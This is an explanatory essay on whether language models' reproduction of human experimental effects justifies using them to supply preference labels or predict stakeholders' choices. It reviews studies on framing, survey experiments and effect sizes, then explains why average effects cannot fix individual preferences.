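# What replicated experimental effects imply for using language models as stand-ins for human preference judgments

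## From simulated experiments to simulated preferences

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question and a description of a person, it will usually produce an answer that such a person might give. Since about 2022, social scientists have used this ability to run surveys and experiments on models in place of people. They prompt the model to act as a simulated respondent, answering as a human participant would, and count each reply as one participant's response.

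When an experimental change raises or lowers people's average answer, it often moves the average answer of language models standing in for them in the same direction. This result has attracted interest well outside psychology, for two uses that require more of a model than an experiment does. Companies that train AI systems need large numbers of human judgments about which of two answers is better, and a model could supply them. Firms and public bodies would like to know what the people affected by a decision would choose, and a model could predict it.

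### How a simulated experiment works

A standard example is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1981. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the full wording. Participants read that an outbreak will probably kill 600 people and choose between two programs. Half of them read a gain version, in which the first program saves 200 people for certain and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The other half read a loss version, in which 400 people die for certain under the first program, while the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. The two versions describe the same outcomes, but 72% of the original participants chose the sure program in the gain version and only 22%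 did in the loss version.

The gap of 50 percentage points is the average treatment effect, which is the difference in the outcome that the experimental condition causes, averaged over participants. The effect's direction is its sign, positive or negative. Rachev and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among 88,181 people in 47 countries in spring 2020. Earlier replications had also found one, though usually with a smaller gap than in 1981.

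To run this on a model, a researcher first writes a persona, a description of the person whose answer the model should give. It may be only a title and a surname, or it may include a long interview. The researcher then adds the stimulus, the text of one condition only, since a human participant would also see only one wording. The model answers by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and the software draws from those probabilities at random, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The researcher records the choice, opens a fresh conversation and repeats the procedure, often with a new persona, until there are enough answers, then does the same for the other condition. The simulated effect is the share of sure choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording.

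Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) ran a bare version of this, with no persona, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. They wrote four scenarios, including a disease outbreak with 600 lives at stake, in both wordings. Every model answered each version 30 times, giving 120 answers per wording from each model. They randomized the order of the two options.

| Respondents | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording | Gap in points |
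|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1981 (disease problem only) | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

All six models showed an effect in the same direction as humans, so scoring them on direction alone would give all six full marks. But the largest gap is almost three times the smallest, and the underlying shares also differ from the human ones. The model rows pool four scenarios, so they can be compared only roughly with the first row.

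The procedure also assumes that each call to the model is one draw from the range of answers that people matching the persona would give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper, describes this as the usual practice and reports an experiment in which a model correctly described a 70/30 split between two answers when asked, but gave the same answer in all 200 separate calls. So 200 calls are not necessarily equivalent to 200 respondents. GPT-4.1 may have shown a milder form of this problem when it chose the safe option every time under the gain wording, where more than a quarter of the 1981 participants gambled.

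Simulation also adds choices for the researcher, who must pick the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the persona, and the way the model reports its answer on a scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tests whether these four choices alone can change how well simulated data match human data.

### History

The practice took shape in two papers. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) simulated survey respondents. It turned the answers of real respondents to the American National Election Studies into short first-person backstories, then had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each person voted. For 2016, this "silicon sample" gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote, compared with 47.7% among the human respondents. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher,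 Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) simulated participants in laboratory studies, with only a title and surname as the persona. In its version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 of 100 simulated participants gave electric shocks to the very end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 participants. The simulation failed when participants were asked to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminum. Most participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly the right number, which no crowd of real people would do.

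### Preference labels and reward models

After its first round of training, a language model can continue text but is a poor assistant. It is hard to write rules for what makes a good assistant, but much easier to show someone two answers and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the technique that grew out of such comparisons.

In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply tells them to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through and rest. A human evaluator picks one of the two, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Developers use labels from many prompts and evaluators to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model adapted to output a single number.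 Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

The main model then writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Evaluators never see most of these answers, which is why the method is efficient and also why errors in the labels matter so much. The score is only a stand-in for what people want, and Lambert describes how optimizing it too much can keep raising the score while the answers get worse.

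AI feedback replaces the person in this arrangement with a language model, which reads the two answers and picks the better one. Its choice becomes the label in the data. In a newer variant, the model first writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that particular prompt, and then grades the answers against it. In both cases, the steps after labeling can stay the same.

This section concerns labels that are supposed to stand for human preferences. A model that produces them is a simulated respondent, whether or not its prompt includes a persona. Other kinds of AI feedback don't depend on simulating people. If a developer wants answers that follow written principles, or code that runs, a model's label is good when it applies the principles correctly or spots the bug, whatever the average person would have said.

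### Two uses

Supplying preference labels and predicting the choices of stakeholders (the people or groups a decision affects) are tasks that go wrong in different ways. They are easy to confuse because both involve a model estimating what somebody would prefer.

Random mistakes in preference labels partly cancel out over a large dataset. A consistent bias does not, because the reward model learns it and applies it to everything it scores. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) suggests what such a bias might look like. Participants edited article summaries for a given audience, and a system tried to learn their preferences from the edits. With GPT-4o playing the user, both learning methods beat a baseline after one round and then stopped improving. With 30 real people, one method showed no improvement over the rounds. The other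 did, but the authors suspect that tired participants had simply started deleting sentences. Each group had only 8 to 13 people, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The texts differed more clearly, with summaries for children averaging 157 tokens (words or pieces of words) when edited by simulated users and 88 when edited by people.

A stakeholder prediction, by contrast, is the end product that someone uses to make a decision. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a commercial system that Dahiya's company, Semilattice, built for a client who wanted to know how small merchants who take card payments in person would answer survey questions. The reported scores are good, but they come from the vendor, and the method relies on questions and answers that a language model extracted from people's public writing. A label can be useful if it matches what most evaluators would say, but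 a forecast for this client is wrong if it matches most people's answers and not the merchants'.

### The inference

The path from simulated experiments to either use runs through four steps:

1. Models reproduce the direction of many average effects found in people.
2. This shows that they have captured how people judge.
3. What has captured how people judge can supply the judgment of a given person or group in a new case.
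4. So its output can replace theirs.

Hardly anyone states the argument this bluntly, but anyone who trusts a simulated preference because a replication succeeded needs something like it.

Simulation is attractive partly because it is cheap. One of the three studies by Argyle and colleagues cost $29 to run on GPT-3, whereas Lambert puts the data budgets for preference training at between $100,000 and $1 million, beyond the reach of many open research groups. A simulation also takes hours, while recruiting people takes weeks. It can also be used for experiments that nobody should run on people. Aher and colleagues mention testing what to say to someone who is suicidal, where the wrong condition would lead to deaths. Perhaps the best argument for simulation is that most product decisions and many policies go ahead without anyone asking the people affected, so a cheap, imperfect prediction could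 improve on a guess. That holds only if the prediction's errors are smaller than the guesser's, which has to be tested.

Premise 1 is the least controversial of the four, and a 2026 study in *Nature* is part of the evidence for it, but "many" does not mean "all". *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on choices between gambles. Models trained for mathematical reasoning barely responded to gain and loss wording, while ordinary conversational models responded more strongly than the people did. The effect in the table above can therefore nearly disappear with a change in training, and more capable models do not necessarily respond more like people. Results for surveys are similarly mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites product surveys in which simulated answers ranked products with about 90% of the reliability of people's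 own repeated answers. It also cites European survey data in which the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was around zero until the prompt named the country, and 0.52 afterwards. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), silicon samples from GPT 5.4, a newer model, still diverged meaningfully from the human reference sample.

The main dispute starts at premise 2. A model can produce the human pattern because it has learned something general about how people decide, or because its training text contained the experiment and its result. Aher and colleagues thought their models had almost certainly read about the classic studies, so they wrote new variants. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested this directly by running the same tasks with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. In gpt-oss-120B, an open model from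 OpenAI, the framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Naming it also raised conformity to a group's obviously wrong answer from 0% to 83%. This shows that the human pattern can appear for reasons that have little to do with how people judge. It does not show that every replication is recalled from training, since the result comes from one model, and two smaller ones hardly conformed under either prompt. The correlations that Ge and colleagues report also suggest caution, since across all their choice problems, no leading model's choices correlated with people's above 0.42. Their test was hard, though, because they probably picked gambles on which people depart most from maximizing expected payoff.

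Premise 3 relies on two inferences, one from the average to a particular person or group and the other from the tested case to a new one. The founding work does not claim the first. Argyle and colleagues write that their idea "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual", and their voting data support this caution. The simulated vote agreed with the matching respondent's reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the election, but the backstories included the person's party and ideology. Among pure independents, for whom party is of little use in predicting the vote, agreement fell to between 53% and 62%, with two candidates to choose from. They did not evaluate the match person by person for the wider set of survey questions in their third study. The second inference is harder to assess because simulated preferences would be most valuable in situations for which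 no human data exist yet.

Step 4 adds the important word "replace". Argyle and colleagues suggest that researchers use silicon samples to test question wordings and choose hypotheses before a human study, once they have validated the model on the topic. An error at that stage wastes some time, but the human study will probably expose it. They also speak of using models in the absence of human data, which is a far stronger proposal. If nobody collects human answers afterwards, no later step can show that the simulated answer was wrong.

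## What a reproduced effect shows

A simulated experiment can match a human one in several senses, and some of them ask much more of a model than others. Suppose researchers test four messages in favor of a policy, and the messages raise people's average support by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points. A simulation could get any of these right:

- the direction, if support rises under every message
- the rank order, if the fourth message works best and the first works worst
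- the size, if the increases are close to 1, 2, 3 and 6 points
- the distribution, if the answers under each message are spread out as people's are, including the firm opponents and those who don't care

A simulation that reproduces the distribution of responses in every condition must also reproduce the effect sizes, because they are calculated from those distributions, but it can get the effect sizes right while getting the distributions wrong. It can also rank the effects correctly and still get the direction of some of them wrong. For example, adding 5 points to every effect leaves their order unchanged but can make a harmful message look helpful.

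### Direction

Researchers mostly test treatments they expect to work, and they tend to define the outcome so that success counts as positive. If 80% of the effects in a collection are positive, a program that always guesses "positive" scores 80%. A model that scores 85% on the same collection makes only a quarter fewer errors than that program. A score for predicting the direction of effects therefore means little without the score for always guessing "positive".

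This makes one widely cited result hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, which measure what people do in everyday settings. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on language models as interviewers, gives the model's accuracy as about 78%. That would be impressive if the possible outcomes had occurred equally often, but if 80% of the experiments had come out the same way, always guessing that outcome would have been more accurate. Accuracy was lower for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, and *Simulating Public Opinion* adds gender and non-Western settings to the list. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how a model would do on these topics, where a public body has particular reason to consult the people affected.

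Direction scores also depend on which effects a researcher counts. Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4, and according to *The AI interviewer* they recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on another variable, as when a message persuades younger people but not older people. Predicting what a particular group would choose often means predicting an interaction. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that the simulation also produced significant effects in many cases where the original experiments had found none. A score based only on original experiments that found significant effects would exclude these false positives.

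### Rank order in 70 survey experiments

The best evidence on rank order comes from a study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Preregistration matters here because a collection of published successes would contain too many large, positive effects.

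The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, the experimental text and the survey question, and asked it to estimate how such people would respond. The effects calculated from its answers correlated strongly with the real ones. Using the team's released archive, Shao and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons for which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real effects lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. An often quoted figure of 0.85 comes from a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used an earlier version of the archive.

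Memorized results cannot fully explain the correlation, because it remained high for studies that had not been published or posted when the model's training data ended. Predictions from several prominent open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, also correlated highly with the real effects, so the result doesn't depend on one company's system.

GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people who predicted the same effects. Averaging forecasts cancels some individual mistakes, so this was a harder test than beating a typical forecaster. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley notes that combining the model's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. So the two must have made partly different mistakes. He also mentions some differences in accuracy between demographic groups, with higher accuracy for white and Republican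 samples.

The correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects than in the main archive, but they remained comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. A megastudy tests many treatments at once, usually against the same outcome. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that treatments with the same goal have similar effects, which are harder to tell apart than the mix of large and small effects in a collection of unrelated experiments. If so, the megastudy result is more relevant to a designer who has to choose among ten versions of the same message.

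### Size

The predicted effects were systematically too large, around twice the real ones by Bickley's account. A correlation does not show this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The four messages from the start of this section show how far correlation can diverge from skill, which here means the proportion by which a predictor reduces the average squared error compared with predicting no effect for every message.

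| Predictor | Predicted effects (real: 1, 2, 3, 6) | Directions right | Correlation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no effect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 4 | undefined | 0 |
| Always the average effect | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 of 4 | undefined | 0.72 |
| Every effect doubled | 2, 4, 6, 12 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Roughly right | 2, 1, 3, 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The doubled predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, but each is wrong by exactly the size of the real effect. Assuming that no message worked would have produced equally large errors. The roughly right predictions put the two weakest messages in the wrong order, which lowers their correlation somewhat, but they are far more useful for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

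GPT-4's real predictions came close to this artificial case. Shao and colleagues calculated a skill of only 0.10 across the 156 comparisons, despite the correlation of 0.81. For each experiment, they then estimated a single multiplier from all the others and applied it to GPT-4's predictions. This raised skill to 0.66. The two skill scores imply a multiplier of roughly one half, in line with Bickley's description. So most of the error in size was a shared exaggeration that a simple correction could remove, but the correction requires results from real people in comparable experiments.

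Another way to test sizes is to check whether each prediction is close enough to the human result. Shao and colleagues required the prediction to fall within 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. GPT-4 passed on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while predicting zero every time passed on 72. Forty-two of GPT-4's passes came on comparisons where predicting zero also passed, so they are weak evidence about the model, although even a predictor that reproduced every human estimate, with GPT-4's level of noise added, would have about half of its passes there. The other 16 are better evidence that GPT-4's predictions did contain real information about size, because a simulation that didn't respond to the treatments would have produced only 1.58 such passes by luck.

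The precision of the human data also limits this kind of test. With a stricter margin of 0.10, the human estimates in 63% of the comparisons were too imprecise for any independent simulation to pass. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each group before a simulation can meet that margin.

Newer models do not always exaggerate effects as GPT-4 did. Shao and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate the participants in a published experiment with 4,003 Americans, in which the treatment group read that 79% of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. Among the human participants, this message had almost no effect on intentions to speak up about the issue (0.007 standard deviations). Sonnet's effect was 0.028, which passed the test for a match. But two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, also passed with small effects in the opposite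 direction, and a prediction of zero would have passed too. The message did change people's beliefs about what other Americans support, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet's simulated participants changed theirs by only 0.065, less than a fifth as much, although the model had recognized the experiment in all 20 checks. Halving Sonnet's prediction, as GPT-4's results would suggest, would have increased the error.

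In Sonnet's simulation, as among people, participants who had most underestimated public support revised their beliefs most. The strength of this relationship was −0.162 in the simulation and −0.182 among people. A simulation can therefore get the pattern of individual responses roughly right while getting the average change badly wrong.

Simulated effects are sometimes the wrong size because simulated participants start from a different baseline than humans. Shao and colleagues also simulated groups of five who had to pool scattered facts to make a decision. In human groups, an AI facilitator raised the number of facts mentioned by 2.9 out of 30. Sonnet's groups already mentioned 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so the number could rise by at most 2.76, which is less than the human estimate. It rose by 1.02. With Mistral, another open-weight model, the facilitator reduced the number of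 facts mentioned.

Forecasts that involve no simulated participants provide more encouraging evidence. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked models to forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training data ended. For effects that could be put on a common scale, the best model had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts did substantially better than predicting either zero or the average effect in other papers. The mean error was larger, at 0.093, because a minority of forecasts missed by a lot. These results show that a model can contain a good deal of information about what experiments find without imitating anyone's judgment.

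### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

People who simulate an untested policy have no real effect to compare with the prediction. They usually check statistical realism instead, which means whether the simulated answers resemble human ones in their averages, their spread or the differences between groups. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this check works.

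A simulation that gives realistic answers might still get an effect wrong, because realism depends on the error within each condition, while the error in the effect is the difference between those errors. Suppose a simulation overstates support for a policy by 20 points in both the treatment and the control group. Its answers are unrealistic, but the errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one average from the other, so the estimated effect is exactly right. Suppose another simulation is 2 points too high in the treatment group and 2 points too low in the control group. Its answers are much closer to the real ones, but its estimated effect is 4 points too large, which could easily be more than the whole real effect.

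Li and Ji used data from an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of 11 climate messages or exercises, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a tedious task that earned up to eight planted trees. Li and Ji put all three measures on a scale from 0 to 100. They wrote a persona for every participant with details such as age, country, education, household appliances and political views, then had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predict that person's answers. For comparison, they fitted two simple regressions that estimated the outcomes from the same information.

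| Predictor | Average error for a person's answer | Average error for a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models' error was 1.07 times that of the regressions on individual answers and 2.10 times on treatment effects. The regressions had an advantage because they had learned from human responses to this experiment and the models had not. But anyone who compared only individual answers would have concluded that the methods were about equally good.

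Countries where the simulated answers were more realistic were barely more likely to have accurate effects. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.10. The correlation may be weak partly because the human data average only about 80 participants per condition in each country. Samples that small make the observed effects imprecise, which pushes correlations toward zero. The same analysis of two other climate experiments, with 20,785 participants in total, also found no consistent relationship.

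Li and Ji's comparison of prompts is harder to attribute to noise, because they tested every prompt against the same human results. They selected prompts using only people in the control group, as a company would have to do before launching something new. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers gave the model the real responses of six similar people, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For action, Claude's error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, based on a theory of environmental behavior, had the model first infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation from the persona. It reduced the error in effects in eight of the nine combinations, but its answers were not consistently more realistic, so a developer looking for realism could easily have rejected it.

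The models also overstated how closely people's behavior follows their beliefs. Among the human participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, it was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the theory-based one. The theory-based prompt gave the most accurate effects but the correlation furthest from the human one, so it is hard to treat accurate effects as a sign that the model has reproduced the process behind them.

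Li and Ji also rewrote some of the messages. When they reversed the argument in the message about scientific consensus, the simulated effect on belief fell by 4.49 points, as expected. The estimates for action did not change consistently with such rewrites. Telling the model that behavior usually changes less than attitudes do reduced the error for one message by about 2 points but increased it for another by about 8. A stakeholder forecast that relies on stated attitudes could go wrong in the same way if the client needs to know what people will do.

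All three models were small, inexpensive, and already dated when the paper appeared in 2026. Larger models may well have smaller errors, as Vivalt's results suggest, and climate is only one subject. But the argument about errors that cancel or add up does not depend on the model. Although a better model can reduce both kinds of error, a check on realism still cannot show that the effects are right.

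### Distributions

A noodle company needs to know whether a coupon raises average sales, and also whether many customers buy one extra pack or a few buy ten. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 to test whether language models can predict both. Participants saw one of three brands of instant noodles with a coupon, a quantity discount, a free gift or a prize draw, for 12 conditions in all. They said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Because nobody had released the data, the models are unlikely to have seen the results.

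Moon and colleagues compared ten models with a baseline that pools all the human answers and predicts the same distribution in every condition, regardless of the promotion. For each question, the table shows the model whose distributions were closest to the human ones. A distance of zero means the distributions are identical, and distances can be compared only within a row.

| Question | Closest model | Correlation across conditions | Model's distance from people | Baseline's distance from people |
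|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Which brand | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.96 | 0.014 | 0.074 |
| How many packs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 1.467 | 0.641 |

The models did best on brand choice, where the closest one reproduced both the pattern across promotions and the shares of the three brands. This is encouraging for preference labels, which also record a choice between a few options. But even here, a model could follow the human pattern closely without matching the human distributions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87, but neither came closer to those distributions than the baseline did.

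No model beat the baseline on the number of packs. The distance in that row is roughly how many packs the answers would have to shift, on average, to turn one distribution into the other, and Gemini's was more than twice the baseline's. Four models bought in every condition. Their purchase rates were still off by less than five percentage points, because people bought about 95% of the time. An evaluation based on average error would have given these models a respectable score even though the promotions had no effect on whether they bought.

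The baseline is made from the human answers, which someone simulating a new product wouldn't have. A model that fails to beat it could still be useful where such answers don't exist. But the comparison shows that a model can produce a plausible average even when its distribution of answers is poor. Asking the models to reason before answering made the distributions worse.

Training on human responses looks more promising. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Their best model's predictions for new studies became 36% more aligned with the distribution of human answers. Language models' poor distributions can therefore be improved, though this improvement came from a very large supply of the human data that simulation is supposed to reduce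 the need for.

### What the second premise has earned

The evidence supports the claim that models contain usable information about which treatments move people's average answers, and by how much relative to one another, especially in text-based surveys of Americans. This is narrower than the second premise of the inference, that reproducing average effects shows a model has captured how people judge. Memorization is unlikely to explain all of these results, because the *Nature* archive includes unpublished studies, but it can still explain individual successes. Researchers need to correct the predicted effect sizes against human results, and a correction that suits one model and one kind of outcome may be wrong for another. A model can also match the distribution of human answers well, as with the noodle brands, but researchers have to check this separately.

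A model can reproduce an experimental effect without judging as people do. The human forecasters in the *Nature* study were about as accurate as GPT-4, but that doesn't mean their own opinions could stand in for those of the American public. A pollster may correctly predict that a message will raise support for a tax while disliking both the message and the tax. The same caution applies to models, although the inference is more tempting for them because their answers in these studies came from simulated participants. Li and Ji's theory-based prompt produced better effects from simulated participants whose attitudes and actions fitted together in a way that people's do not.

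A model that ranks messages reasonably well is useful to someone who has ten messages and the budget to test three. Using the same model to supply preferences requires more than a good ranking, because an average effect describes how a group's answers change and doesn't show what any one member prefers.

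## Why an average effect does not fix anyone's preference

A model that predicted every average effect exactly could still be wrong about what most people prefer, and about what any particular person prefers. Different sets of individual preferences can produce the same average effect, so better predictions of average effects will not solve this problem.

### Two answers per person, only one observed

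Statisticians analyze experiments in terms of potential outcomes, the answers that one person would give under each condition. For example, an experiment might ask people to choose between a short and a long answer from an AI assistant, with half of them first reading a note that the user is in a hurry. Every participant has two potential outcomes, the choice they would make without the note and the choice they would make with it. Any difference between the two is the effect of the note on that person.

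Nobody can observe both, because a participant who has read the note cannot unread it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it. One is to assume what would have happened otherwise, as people do when they flick a light switch and assume that the room would have stayed dark if they hadn't. The other is to estimate the average effect instead of individual effects. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the difference between their averages is a fair estimate of the average effect.

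Say 40 of every 100 people choose the short answer without the note and 60 choose it with the note. The average effect is 20 points. Some people may switch in the opposite direction, since a person in a hurry might want the long answer to avoid having to ask again. Call the number of people who switch away from the short answer *w*. The other three numbers follow:

- The 40 people who choose the short answer without the note include the *w* who would switch away, so 40 − *w* choose it either way.
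- The 60 who choose it with the note consist of those 40 − *w* people and the ones who switch to it, so 20 + *w* switch to it.
- That leaves 40 − *w* people who choose the long answer either way.

None of these numbers can be negative, so *w* can be anything from 0 to 40.

| Always short | Switch to short | Switch away from short | Always long | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 points |
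| 24 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 20 points |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 points |

The note makes no difference to 80 people in the top row and changes everyone's choice in the bottom row, but an experiment would produce the same two percentages in every case.

Tian and Pearl (2013) give the general formula in *Probabilities of Causation*. If a share *p* chooses an option in the first condition and a share *q* in the second, the share who switch to it is at least *q* − *p* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *q* and 1 − *p*. They proved that nobody can narrow these limits without further data or assumptions. A larger experiment would measure the 40% and the 60% more precisely but would still leave a range of 20 to 60 switchers.

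For the 1981 disease problem, with its shares of 72% and 22%, the formula puts the share of people whom the gain wording would move to the sure program between 50% and 72%. Up to 22% could have moved the other way. The ends of such a range are unlikely in practice. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that the upper limit requires that nobody would choose the option in both conditions, or that nobody would reject it in both. But the experiment doesn't show where in the range the true share lies.

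A researcher can give the same simulated persona both versions in separate conversations and count how many personas switch, but the human experiment has no corresponding count to check this against. Simulations with 20 and 60 switchers to the short answer could both match the human averages perfectly.

The same persona may describe different people in the two conversations. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), the experimental condition can change the simulated user's unstated traits, so the two conditions in effect draw on different populations. Researchers can look for this by asking about something the condition could not have affected, such as where the user grew up, and checking whether the answers differ between conditions. Specifying the relevant traits in the persona substantially reduced these unintended changes.

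### A contrast is not a level

Now run the hurry experiment on a model and suppose it produces these results:

| | Short answer, without the note | Short answer, with the note | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| Model | 70% | 90% | +20 points |

The model reproduces the human effect exactly in direction and size. But without the note, most people prefer the long answer, while the model usually picks the short one.

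The 30-point error cancels out when the effect is calculated as the difference between two conditions, but it remains in a preference label, which records a choice in only one. A developer who used this model to label answers for users in no hurry would mostly record the choice that most people reject.

The harm from such an error depends on how evenly people are divided. A 30-point error in favor of the short answer reverses the majority label if between 20% and 50% of people prefer that answer. If only 10% do, the label is still correct.

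Chandramouli and Gernand's framing experiment is a rough example. GPT-4o's framing effect was not far from the human one, but under the loss wording it chose the sure option 59% of the time, compared with 22% of people, so most people rejected the option GPT-4o usually chose.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe a common approach in which researchers validate a model on one set of human results and then use it where they have none. In one of their examples, Xie and colleagues reproduced the direction and significance of effects in trust games and argued that the models could be used to study human trust more broadly. Hullman and colleagues consider a match in direction and significance a coarse form of validation. It is even coarser for someone who needs labels, because it doesn't check how often the model and people choose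 the same option.

### An average effect can point away from the preferred option

A positive average effect does not guarantee that people would pick the favored option in a direct comparison. In an experiment from *Less Is Better* (Hsee, 1998), students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One group saw 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and would pay $1.66 on average. Another group saw 7 ounces overflowing a 5-ounce cup and would pay $2.26. A third group saw both servings side by side and would pay more for the larger one, $1.85 against $1.56.

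A simulation could exactly reproduce the 60-cent difference between the separate groups, but anyone who took that difference for a preference would conclude that people prefer the smaller serving. Preference labels usually come from side-by-side comparisons, so a match on separate judgments is evidence about a different task. The reversal is also somewhat less certain than Hsee's figures suggest. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), a conference talk on a replication with 403 participants, reports that the smaller serving's advantage in separate judgments replicated at less than half its original size, and that support for the side-by-side result was weaker.

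Political scientists have argued over a related problem in conjoint experiments, in which participants choose between invented candidates whose features vary at random. The usual result is the average effect of a feature, such as a candidate's gender, on the chance of being chosen. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that this effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, presents their example of five voters:

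| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Republican man | Republican woman | Democratic man | Democratic woman |
| Two | Democratic woman | Republican woman | Democratic man | Republican man |

Three of the five voters prefer the man whenever both candidates belong to the same party. But across all possible contests, being a man lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen by an average of one fifteenth, or about 7 percentage points. The three voters care more about party than gender, so they rank men only one place higher than women on average. The other two rank women two places higher on average. Added up over all five voters, women's lead of four places exceeds men's lead of three, so the average effect favors women.

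AI answers also differ in many features at once. Suppose a simulation correctly reproduces the finding that a friendly tone raises an answer's average chance of winning a comparison. Most evaluators might still prefer the plainer of two otherwise identical answers if the minority who like friendliness care about tone much more than the majority do.

### Matching every majority

Suppose the model gets the levels right as well, so that its choice is always the majority's. If 60% of people prefer answer A in every pair, a stand-in that always picks A matches every majority. It also agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. But how that agreement is distributed depends on who dissents. Here are three possibilities for a group of five people:

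| Who dissents | Agreement with each person |
|---|---|
| The same two people every time | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Everyone equally often | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Three people, each on two pairs out of three | 100%, 100%, 33%, 33%, 33% |

In every row, three of the five people prefer A in each pair, so average agreement with the stand-in is 60%. If the same two people always dissent, the stand-in never agrees with them. In the bottom row, most of the group disagree with the stand-in on most pairs, even though it sides with the majority on each one. Social choice theorists call this Anscombe's paradox.

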